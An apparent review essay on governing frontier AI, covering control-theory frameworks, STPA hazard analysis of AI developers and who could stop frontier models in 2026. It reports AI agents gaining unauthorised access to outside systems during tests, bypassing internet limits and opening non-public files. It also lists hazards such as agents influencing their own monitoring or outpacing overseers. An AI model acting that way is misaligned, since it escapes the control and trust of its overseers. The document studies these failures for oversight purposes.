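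A follow-up paper, *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026), proposes preventing violations instead of correcting them. It uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place only when certain conditions hold. Designers mark some arrangements of tokens as forbidden and restrict the moves that could lead to them. In triage, a patient's token might not be able to reach "sent to the waiting room" until another token showed that a nurse had signed. This would stop the software from skipping the nurse, though she could still sign without looking. The paper defines governance as "legitimate modification" of the net, but a diagram can't be used to determine whose modifications are legitimate.

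*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical work, is closer to something a hospital could install. It regulates the software's autonomy, which falls when something goes wrong, whereas Basir's score measures the autonomy of people. The framework grants autonomy separately for each combination of task, version of the care pathway and hospital unit. To gain it, the software must have a stable rate of safety interceptions and few rollbacks. If gaps between patient groups cross a threshold, a circuit breaker reduces what the software may do unaided. A demonstration console gives operators an emergency stop and a log whose integrity they can verify. The console is evidence that such controls can be built into software, but not that they make patients safer.

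### From chips to society

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) covers much more than a single AI system in use. Perrier argues that AI safety research is too closely tied to observations of particular models, and that nobody has worked out how its many methods fit together. His Alignment Control Stack sorts these methods into ten layers, each with its own measurements and controls. The table gives examples from each layer.

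| Layer | Measurements | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Temperature, power use, processing speed | Voltage regulation, job scheduling |
| System software | Memory use, records of blocked operations | Resource limits, isolated environments |
| AI framework | Size and stability of training updates | Caps on the size of an update |
| Model architecture | Number of parameters, computing cost | Removing less important connections |
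| Training process | Errors on training and validation data | Filtering data, changing the objective |
| Behavioural output | Accuracy, toxicity scores | Output filters, referral to a person |
| Interpretability | How faithfully explanations match the model | Editing or disabling internal parts |
| Preference and reward | Human ratings, failures that testers provoke | Training on human feedback, written principles |
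| Multi-agent and social | Rates of cooperation and conflict | Incentives, communication rules |
| Societal impact | Jobs, inequality, public trust, polarisation | Laws, standards, audits, public debate |

Perrier expects problems at one layer to need remedies at another. If regulators found that a recruitment model was excluding older applicants, for example, its developer might have to change the training data. An output filter would be quicker, but it would leave in place the model's tendency to exclude them.

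The stack shows where somebody could intervene, but gives much less detail about who has the authority to do so. Perrier leaves the societal layer mainly to legislatures, professional bodies and public debate, and he doesn't rank their authority or say what happens when they disagree with a developer. Hazard analysis is the method for mapping who can give orders to whom. His measurements of society also include changes in people's beliefs. A government could use these measurements to judge the effects of AI or to monitor public opinion.

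#### A controller for two weights

Perrier's worked example links the training of a model to its outputs. In simplified form:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c · w(t) + noise

The model's weights are w, and training adjusts them by u. The output y is a score, such as toxicity, which the equations treat as a weighted sum of the model's weights, with coefficients c. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, estimates the weights from the score. The controller then chooses adjustments that keep the score near a target and the weights near chosen values without being too large. Perrier says this combination of filter and controller is provably the best possible.

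The proof needs conditions that the example doesn't meet once the model has more than one weight. Suppose it has two, and the score is their sum. Weights of 3 and 5 then give the same score as weights of 1 and 7. Observing the score for longer doesn't help, because the difference between the weights never affects it. If noise disturbs the weights separately, the error in the estimate of that difference keeps growing, and the steady filter that Perrier uses doesn't exist. The controller could still hold the score near its target, but it couldn't accurately estimate the individual weights, which it was also supposed to regulate.

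A developer could avoid this problem by reading the weights directly, but an outside regulator who received only test scores could not. Two models with the same toxicity score might differ in everything the score doesn't measure. Perrier calls the example a toy, while a real model has billions of weights, and its outputs are not weighted sums of them.

He expects the objection that such models are too complex for control theory, and answers that its methods for handling uncertainty can give useful bounds from rough models. That may be true, but he doesn't calculate a bound for any real model. He also responds to the objection from Goodhart's law, saying that the law applies to every method that optimises a measure and that designers can use robust control to plan for the worst case. But designers can plan only for the cases they include in their model, and people or AI systems that exploit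 a measure tend to look for cases the designers left out. His paper argues for a programme of research and reports no experiments.

### Company agents and the error budget

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that a company running large numbers of AI agents has to govern them at four scales, each of which needs a different science: control theory for the single agent, complexity science for groups of agents, cybernetics for the people who supervise them, and reliability engineering for the whole fleet.

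| Scale | What the company measures | How it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Drift from its task, attempted rule violations, spending | Makes it revise an action, removes a tool or stops it |
| A group | How many further failures each failure causes | Isolates groups and cuts connections |
| Supervisors | Whether they can keep up at the busiest times | Sends them only the cases that need a person |
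| The fleet | Bad decisions, against a fixed allowance | Reduces autonomy or withdraws a release |

Failures can spread through a group even when every agent appears healthy. In one hypothetical case, an agent mistakes a harmless login for a stolen password and records this in notes that other agents share. The other agents act on the note and start locking accounts. If each failure causes 0.8 more on average, one initial mistake leads to about five failures in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5). If the average is above one, failures can keep multiplying until something stops them. Easy deployment makes this worse, since 10 agents form 45 possible pairs and 100 agents form 4,950.

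Telukunta and colleagues govern the fleet with an error budget, which engineers use to decide how much failure an online service can tolerate. If a company wants 99% of 50,000 monthly decisions to be acceptable, it has a budget of 500 bad ones. Agents can do more unaided while plenty of the budget remains, and more decisions go to people as it runs out. Agents can therefore gain or lose autonomy depending on how they perform, which is a sensible improvement on permanent approval. But the budget counts only the errors that somebody finds, so a company with poor monitoring would appear to have a reliable fleet and would give it more freedom. The budget also can't prevent a single irreversible mistake, so the framework requires a person to approve high-consequence actions in advance.

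#### Can oversight pass a variety test?

Telukunta and colleagues also try to turn Ashby's law into a test of human oversight. They first require that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the overseer's state is known. If H(O) is also an entropy, the condition can never fail. The right-hand side is the amount of information that the overseer's state carries about the agents, which cannot exceed the overseer's own entropy. A supervisor who approved or rejected each action by tossing a coin would pass.

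Their other condition requires the variety of situations that people can handle, multiplied by the help they get from tools, to at least match the variety that the agents produce at peak load. If supervisors can deal with 200 kinds of situation and the agents produce 10,000, the tools must multiply their capacity by 50. Telukunta and colleagues call this a falsifiable test, although they concede that companies would struggle to measure the quantities precisely. A tool that condenses 10,000 situations into 200 summaries might also meet the target by leaving out details that mattered.

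They propose using the test to check compliance with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. They say this duty applies from August 2026, but an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

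The company keeps control in this design. Software handles routine problems, other AI systems investigate unusual ones, and people decide the remaining cases. The most serious alerts go straight to an executive, as in Beer's alarm channel. Regulators might ask to see the records, but customers and the public have no part in setting or spending the budget.

#### Three studies of the problem

Telukunta and colleagues offer more evidence than Basir or Perrier, but it concerns the problem, not their solution. They collected 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that 82% involved more than one of the four scales. Language models did the initial coding, and the lead author settled disagreements. When models from two companies coded the same incidents, they agreed fairly well on the main cause but very little on the contributing causes. If one model had listed supervision and fleet operations,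 and the other had listed fleet operations and group effects, the overlap would have been one in three. The average overlap was 0.173, about half that. This disagreement casts more doubt on which scales contributed to the failures than on whether more than one did.

They also examined 22 software tools for managing agents. None fully covered the interactions between agents, and only three covered them in part. They then scored 35 company deployments from public documents and put all of them in the lowest of five bands of maturity. Their formula gives 60% of the weight to a company's weakest layer, but this made little difference to most of the results. Without this weighting, the most common set of scores averages 0.19, still below the 0.25 needed for the next band. They also counted anything a company hadn't documented publicly as absent, which probably mattered more. They report that two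 of their predictions were wrong, including that supervision would be the weakest layer.

None of the three studies compares companies that use the framework with companies that don't. Telukunta and colleagues draw on their own experience of running large fleets of agents. They report that override switches, rollbacks and circuit breakers stayed useful only when staff practised using them. This is believable, but they give no figures.

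## How do safety engineers map control over a frontier AI developer?

Perrier's stack mostly leaves open who may order an intervention. Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and railways can map such authority with a method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Since 2025, researchers have tried it on companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

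### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of safety analysis mostly look for parts that could fail. A fault tree, for example, starts from a bad event such as an explosion and works back to the valve or sensor whose failure could have caused it. Leveson thinks these methods miss a growing number of accidents. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying, "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed." She blames the design of systems and the interactions between their parts, which software makes more complicated.

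An AI developer could easily have an accident like this. Suppose a monitor flags suspicious code from an AI agent within a minute, a reviewer reads every flagged case within 30 minutes, and the company's software installs new code after ten minutes. Harmful code could then run for 20 minutes before anyone looks at it, and replacing a part wouldn't help because all three already meet their specifications.

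Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In a definition that Diemert and Weber (2023) quote in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, she attributes accidents to inadequate control or inadequate enforcement of limits on behaviour that affects safety. A longer version of the passage, reproduced in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), applies this to every level at which people develop and operate a system, so the fault may lie with a manager or a regulator as well as a machine. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argues that the best accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about social and organisational causes.

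Leveson calls her model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, each controller has a "process model", which for a human controller means their beliefs about whatever they control. Under Conant and Ashby's theorem, a bare rule for responding would count as a model, but Leveson is interested in beliefs that can be false or out of date. For instance, a board that thinks its AI model can't send emails won't ask who checks the emails it sends.

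### Four steps, from losses to causes

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use these ideas to find dangers before an accident happens. Analysts use STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to look for software faults, human confusion, flawed assumptions and requirements that nobody wrote down (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*).

Suppose a customer complains that a developer's coding assistant has started adding a security flaw to the programs it writes. The developer's board, its safety team, the deployment team that runs the model, and an outside regulator all have a say in whether to suspend the assistant.

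Analysts begin by naming losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here they might choose the theft of customers' data and deaths caused by the failure of an emergency service. They then name hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the assistant stays in use while it is adding flaws that a thief might find. Another is that the assistant is switched off while an ambulance service needs it to keep its dispatch software running.

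Analysts reverse a hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the assistant must not stay in use while it is adding flaws". They also write constraints for when the first one fails. For example, somebody must notice the flaws and suspend the assistant before customers install the code.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a map of who can instruct whom and what information comes back. It is usually a diagram, but a table can hold the same information:

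| Who instructs | Whom or what | Instruction | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Board | Suspend the assistant | Incident reports within 15 days |
| Board | Safety team | Budget, limits on risk | A report every month |
| Board | Deployment team | Sales targets, orders to suspend | Revenue figures every week |
| Safety team | Deployment team | Request to suspend | Agreement or refusal |
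| Deployment team | Assistant | Switch off, restore an earlier version | Logs, customers' complaints |

The map already shows some problems. The safety team can only ask for a suspension, the board hears about revenue four times as often as about safety, and complaints go to the team with sales targets.

Analysts then go through the instructions and ask how each could lead to a hazard. STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action:

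| What is wrong with the instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The board doesn't order a suspension, although the assistant is still adding flaws |
| It is the wrong instruction | The regulator orders a suspension over a false alarm, and the ambulance service's dispatch software fails |
| It comes at the wrong time | The deployment team suspends the assistant after customers have installed the flawed code |
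| It lasts for the wrong time | The deployment team ends the suspension before anyone has tested the repair |

A suspension can prevent a loss in one situation and cause one in another, so analysts have to consider the dangers of both stopping and continuing.

Finally, they trace the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. The suspension might come late because the deployment team knows about the flaw but waits until the end of the sales quarter, or because the complaint sits unread in a queue. The team might also give the order promptly but send it to the wrong version of the assistant. Or the assistant might stop at once, while the flawed code it wrote last week keeps running on customers' computers.

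The company's own procedure can also cause delay. Suppose the safety team confirms the flaw at noon on Monday and asks to suspend the assistant, the deployment team refuses, and the board cannot meet until 4 p.m. on Thursday. If customers install 50 flawed programs an hour, they install 3,800 in those 76 hours. The company could avoid most of these installations by letting the safety team suspend the assistant until the board meets.

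That solution adds a new instruction to the map, and analysts must examine this instruction in the same way. If the safety team twice orders the deployment team to stop the assistant when there is no danger, the deployment team may hesitate to obey the third time, when the danger is real.

### What did the method find at AI developers?

Researchers published three applications of STPA to frontier AI in 2025 and 2026. All three analysed imagined systems, because the researchers did not have inside access to a company.

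In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) considered an AI agent that helps a company's researchers but might send confidential code to outsiders. He took the scenario from a sketch of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) studied a generic loop in which people control a process that contains an AI system. For each part of the loop, they considered how features of AI could make control fail, then compiled their answers into a table of prompts for engineers.

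Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a developer whose own staff use a coding agent. They reconstructed its controls from companies' published safety frameworks and reports and from laws in California and the European Union. They identified eight hazards:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- Its work enters the company's code without an effective independent check.
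- Important warnings reach people only after software has filtered them.
- The safeguards don't match the agent's abilities or autonomy.
- Staff give it a problem beyond what the company has validated it for.
- It acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
- It influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it.
- Other systems depend on it in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

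#### Who would stop the model?

Mylius found all four kinds of unsafe action in the decision to shut the agent down. Staff might fail to shut it down during a leak, shut it down when there was no leak, act too late, or keep it off for longer than necessary. In one scenario, commercial pressure causes the delay. Safety staff notice an attempted leak, but the heads of research want the work finished, and the safety staff lack the authority to overrule them. The safety staff persuade themselves that closer monitoring will be enough, and the code leaks.

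People with full authority might not use it either. Barrett and colleagues point out that a company may need the revenue from an AI system, a public service may be unable to run without the system, and the people who backed it may have staked their reputations on it. They also describe officials who relax a safety rule after a quiet period because they mistake good luck for proof that the rule was unnecessary.

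Carlucci and colleagues asked whether public documents even identify who could stop a model. They used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which looks for gaps in the plan for a system. The documents mention a capability to pause or restrict a model in use, but they don't name anyone who holds that power or describe any feedback that person would receive. They also don't name who maintains the policy on what a model may access, who assesses catastrophic risk, or who reports incidents to the regulator. California law requires companies to assess the risk and report the incidents, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who does so.

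Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name an officer who can expand the use of a model, by allowing temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Their table of controls weakens this claim, because it lists the same officer as having the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment when deciding how far to scale up. The claim that the documents name nobody who can pause a model already in use is better supported, though they accept that a company may have given someone the job without saying so publicly.

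#### What did other methods miss?

Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would not have revealed any of these problems. This is true, but the comparison is undemanding because such tests don't examine the company at all. An experienced manager might have identified many of these problems in a morning.

Mylius claims that STPA can find causes that unstructured discussions may miss. He compared his results with the safety case sketch, which its writers had not intended to be complete, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Barrett and colleagues made no comparison and don't claim that their approach is the best. A fairer test would have one team use STPA and another use a different structured method on the same developer, then compare how many of the later incidents each team had predicted.

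STPA also has blind spots. Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. They showed how sound controls could decay over months as staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the agent writes more code. Each of these decisions is reasonable but weakens the controls. A new model could create a similar gap overnight if the monitors were still set up for the old one. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits for this reason, citing Leveson's observation that organisations become complacent when nothing has gone wrong.

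The best evidence of practical value comes from outside AI safety. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. According to Google's account, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, co-wrote that account.

#### Did anyone check the results?

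None of the three papers names an outside team that checked its work. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios. They write that these were "independently verified" but don't say by whom. A separate copy of the model then grouped the scenarios into 35 types. The researchers warn that using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

The researchers are also closely connected. Sean Fillingham worked on both of the later papers, Mylius gave advice on both, and Thomas reviewed Mylius's paper. Such ties are normal in a new field, but they make the agreement between the papers weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

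Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts could draw a different map from the same documents, and that nobody can tell whether the problems actually occur without data from inside a company. They don't rank the hazards because no public figures show how often each arises or how much harm it does. This is better than inventing figures, but it leaves a safety team with 35 types of scenario and no advice on which to tackle first.

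### Who draws the map?

Analysts choose which losses to count before they draw any diagram, and that choice is political. In Mylius's analysis, all six losses fall on the company, including lost research productivity, and the unsafe actions include keeping the agent off for too long. He notes that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as harm to national security. Carlucci and colleagues also list six losses, all to the developer, including lost revenue and damage to its reputation. They leave society outside the system because they think including it would make the analysis too diffuse, though they admit that leaving it out seems to understate the stakes.

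Suppose the board removed the theft of customers' data from the list of losses for the coding assistant and added a fall in revenue. Leaving the flawed assistant in use would then count as unsafe only if it cost the company money, and suspending it could itself become a hazard. The analysts could follow all four steps correctly and still recommend that the company keep selling the assistant.

Barrett and colleagues' example raises the same problem for a state. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent, under a legal order, to read terrorism suspects' private chats and flag any plans for a bombing. Their list of losses has one entry, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. In one scenario, the agent gives weight to privacy and doesn't flag some conversations that would identify people, and the analysis treats this as a cause of failure. A row in their detailed table mentions people harmed by false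 alarms, but the list of losses has no entry for wrongful intrusion. If analysts added "officers read the conversations of people who planned nothing", then flagging too freely or watching someone for too long would also count as unsafe.

The usual diagram is also biased, because it puts controllers at the top, with instructions going down and information going up. Customers and citizens appear near the bottom, if at all, and can contribute only feedback, like the Chilean viewers with Beer's proposed dial. A reader could easily overlook that a subordinate may be right to disobey, and conclude that every problem needs a firmer order from above or more data from below. Barrett and colleagues describe cases in which the AI agent disobeys because it understands the danger better than its controllers do, and forcing it to comply makes an attack more likely. Human subordinates can also understand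 a danger better than the people directing them.

But drawing the map can also expose power that nobody checks. Carlucci and colleagues recorded no feedback to the officer who decides how far to scale up and can allow use before an audit. They also found no channel for replying to employees who report concerns. On the coding assistant's map, the regulator has nobody above it and hears nothing from the ambulance service that its suspension order might harm. Analysts could add a court that can overturn the order, a legislature that can change the regulator's powers, and voters who can replace the legislators, which would put the public at the top of the map as well as at the bottom.

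STPA allows these additions but doesn't require them. Analysts have a reason to add the court only if they have counted a wrongful suspension as a loss. A secret police force could use the same method to discover that its informers report too slowly, and would then add surveillance to improve the feedback. Letting employees, customers and critics help decide which losses count would make a one-sided map less likely.

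Outsiders also need to see enough of the map to dispute it. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures, such as how long they take to act on an alert, and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, perhaps a national AI safety institute. This would protect details that an attacker could use, but the public would have to trust the auditor's reading of the unpublished data.

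## Who can observe and stop frontier AI today, and how quickly?

The flawed coding assistant stayed in use for 76 hours because the board couldn't meet before Thursday. Governments usually take far longer to act. A long delay leaves a fault in place, and a correction that would have worked earlier can then make matters worse.

### Why late corrections overshoot

Suppose the water in a shower should be at 38 °C but comes out at 33 °C. The person in the shower keeps adjusting the tap in proportion to the error they feel. Because the water takes time to travel along the pipe, they are reacting to an error from some steps ago:

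next error = present error − k × (error d steps ago)

Here k is the strength of the correction and d is the delay. The temperature settles only if k is above zero and below a limit that depends on d. The table gives that limit and shows what happens when k is 0.8.

| Delay | k must be below | Temperature at each step, in °C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 33, 37, 37.8, 38 |
| One step | 1 | 33, 33, 37, 41, 41.8, 39.4, 36.4, 35.2 |
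| Two steps | About 0.62 | 33, 33, 33, 37, 41, 45, 45.8, 43.4, 37.8, 31.6, 27.2 |

With no delay, the water is almost at the right temperature after two steps. With a one-step delay, it swings between too hot and too cold but gradually settles. With a two-step delay, adjusting the tap in the same way produces larger and larger swings.

The general limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), with the angle in radians, and it shrinks as the delay d grows. An agency that adjusted its rules every month using data a year old could safely correct only about an eighth of the error each month. If it corrected more, it might ban a type of model after developers had repaired the fault, then lift the ban just as the next fault appeared.

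Gentle corrections don't help if the problem grows on its own. Suppose the error doubles at every step unless an agency acts. An agency with current data can reduce the error using any k between 1 and 3, but if its data are one step old, no value of k works. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators and badly timed interventions among the ways a control loop can fail, and treat too little reaction time as a form of insufficient variety.

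### What changes while a rule is on its way

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic (2026) estimates in *When AI builds itself* that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if a rule takes 18 months to go from draft to enforcement, the horizon doubles 4.5 times and grows about 23-fold. A rule written for models that could manage one-hour tasks would then apply to models that could manage tasks of about 23 hours.

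That figure depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would make the multiple about 70 instead of 23. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, seven months, would make it about six. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can say with much confidence when a model reaches 23 hours.

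The horizon is also a poor measure of danger. It covers mainly software tasks, and a model that can work for 23 times as long isn't 23 times as likely to hurt anyone. A ban on breaking into other people's computers makes sense however capable models become, but tests for particular abilities may be out of date before anyone runs them.

### Who holds which powers

By December 2026, powers to observe frontier AI were much more widespread than powers to stop it. The table covers AI-specific powers and ordinary law enforcement.

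| Who | What they can observe | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whatever they log, including training and internal tests | Their own training, tests and products, at once |
| European Commission | Documents and models, including source code | Availability of a model in the EU, through requests backed by fines |
| US federal government | What companies submit voluntarily, and evidence of crimes | Little in advance, though it can prosecute afterwards |
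| US states | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Little in advance, though attorneys general can investigate afterwards |
| Outside evaluators | What developers show them | Nothing |

#### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents from developers. *Article 92* of the Act also lets it evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and ask for the source code. *Article 93* lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

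These powers come with procedures that protect companies from arbitrary orders but take time. To check whether a developer is complying, the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the documents are insufficient, and it must first consult a board of member states. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access or action.

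Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on the models. In control terms, these three channels are extra sensors that don't depend on the developer's account.

The hardest case so far began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that, during tests, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, also during tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites an earlier press report, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.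 On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Europe's regulator was still reading answers. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because the office had no enforcement powers in July. But it may also lack authority over what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, and lawyers disagree about how far the research exemption extends. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. In any case, the power to withdraw a model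 from the market is poorly suited to dealing with an agent that was never on the market.

#### The United States

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. In June, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as self-regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both.

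CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January. These steps should make more people able to notice a problem, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the government has not stated a penalty for missing a deadline.

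Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring expects the force to report within 120 days, by about 1 February. The force has no known power to stop anything. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that nothing released by the time of its publication gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

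The Justice Department has enforcement powers, and in November it announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force's targets include misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Prosecutors can deter a company from breaking the law, but they normally act after the damage is done.

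States have gone further in requiring companies to allow outside scrutiny. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits. California's new laws create a process for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for developers to choose unqualified ones. Congress is considering a similar combination of risk management and independent evaluation in the FRONTIER Act.

Antitrust law could complicate any joint slowdown, and a company may need legal clearance before stopping alongside its rivals. Crowell & Moring note that private plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, and that regular meetings to set standards under the accord may raise the same concern.

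#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. An evaluator who works inside a company every day could notice a fault long before a yearly auditor would. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. An embedded evaluator without that power can still warn the board or, if the contract allows it, the public.

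### Twelve weeks in the Medicare case

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on 18 June 2026 in the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

The company took between 44 and 74 days to find out, depending on when in August it did, and the government found out 10 to 40 days after that. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have removed nearly all of the second delay but would not have shortened the first. Even if the government had held full legal power to shut the agent down, it would have had no reason to use it for 12 weeks.

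Developers have sometimes stopped much faster. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces one pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI took at most five days to respond by the first account, and weeks or months by the second.

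OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some work earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks in August on models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

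These pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop work worth a lot of money without waiting for a law, but weaker evidence that it will do so whenever it should. In each case the company chose what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI said after the September incident that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which makes it both the controller and the judge of whether the correction worked. A company also has to notice a problem before it can stop, and the Medicare files show how long noticing can take even at a firm with full access to its own logs.

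### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues focus mainly on this gap between technical and institutional control. An off-switch gives a company technical control, but institutional control also requires identifiable people with enough information, authority, independence and time to use it. They argue that organisations give control away through one delegation after another, until nobody is in a position to refuse.

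They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can reject a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check? An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and either a stop that the organisation has used or tested or an admission that it has done neither.

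The last requirement is useful because a power that nobody exercises may not work. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its regulatory powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

#### A name, a supervisor and two clocks

The first proposed measure is a record of each consequential decision, written before anyone acts on it. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed. The public would get a summary, but the names of objectors would stay with the supervisor so that a junior employee could object safely. Reviewers would judge how the person decided as well as the outcome, since executives might otherwise choose whatever was easiest to defend.

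The record would also cover AI agents, which can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date after which it would stop unless renewed. Expiry dates are a simple way to limit how long an agent can run unnoticed. If agents expired after 30 days, a forgotten one would stop within a month, unless somebody renewed the whole list without reading it.

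As a second measure, Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn the embedded evaluator into a supervisor with the power to stop three actions: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Laboratories would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own supervisor directly, and the chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor. The proposal is modelled on bank supervision, in which banks take warnings seriously because they know an order can follow.

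The remaining measure consists of two published times for each new generation of model, how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a laboratory finishes three models a year and its reviewers can check only two, the backlog grows by one model a year, and the laboratory must hire more reviewers, hold a model back or accept a thinner review. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings "review debt". They want each laboratory to state in advance what reviewers must complete before the next major step begins.

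They caution that a review's length does not show its quality, and that a laboratory can make its building time look shorter by starting the clock late. They also think the delay between a warning sign and a proper assessment is worth recording. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider importance only after an audit in July. Outsiders would have learned more about the company's control from the publication of that two-month interval than from a description of its safety committee.

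A laboratory could start publishing its records, times and limits now, without waiting for its rivals. The supervisor's power would need a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only a law could bind a laboratory that wanted to leave. This order is practical, but the commitments that could stop a dangerous project come last, after the easiest ones.

The evidence for the proposal is also thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 older mechanisms, from juries to product recalls, and found that almost all began as a single rule that others later built on. But they chose the 50 themselves, and a rule that nobody built on would be unlikely to appear on such a list. They say that theory can't establish that their measures would work. They also disclose that three of them develop tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the proposal.

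### Stopping automatically or asking first

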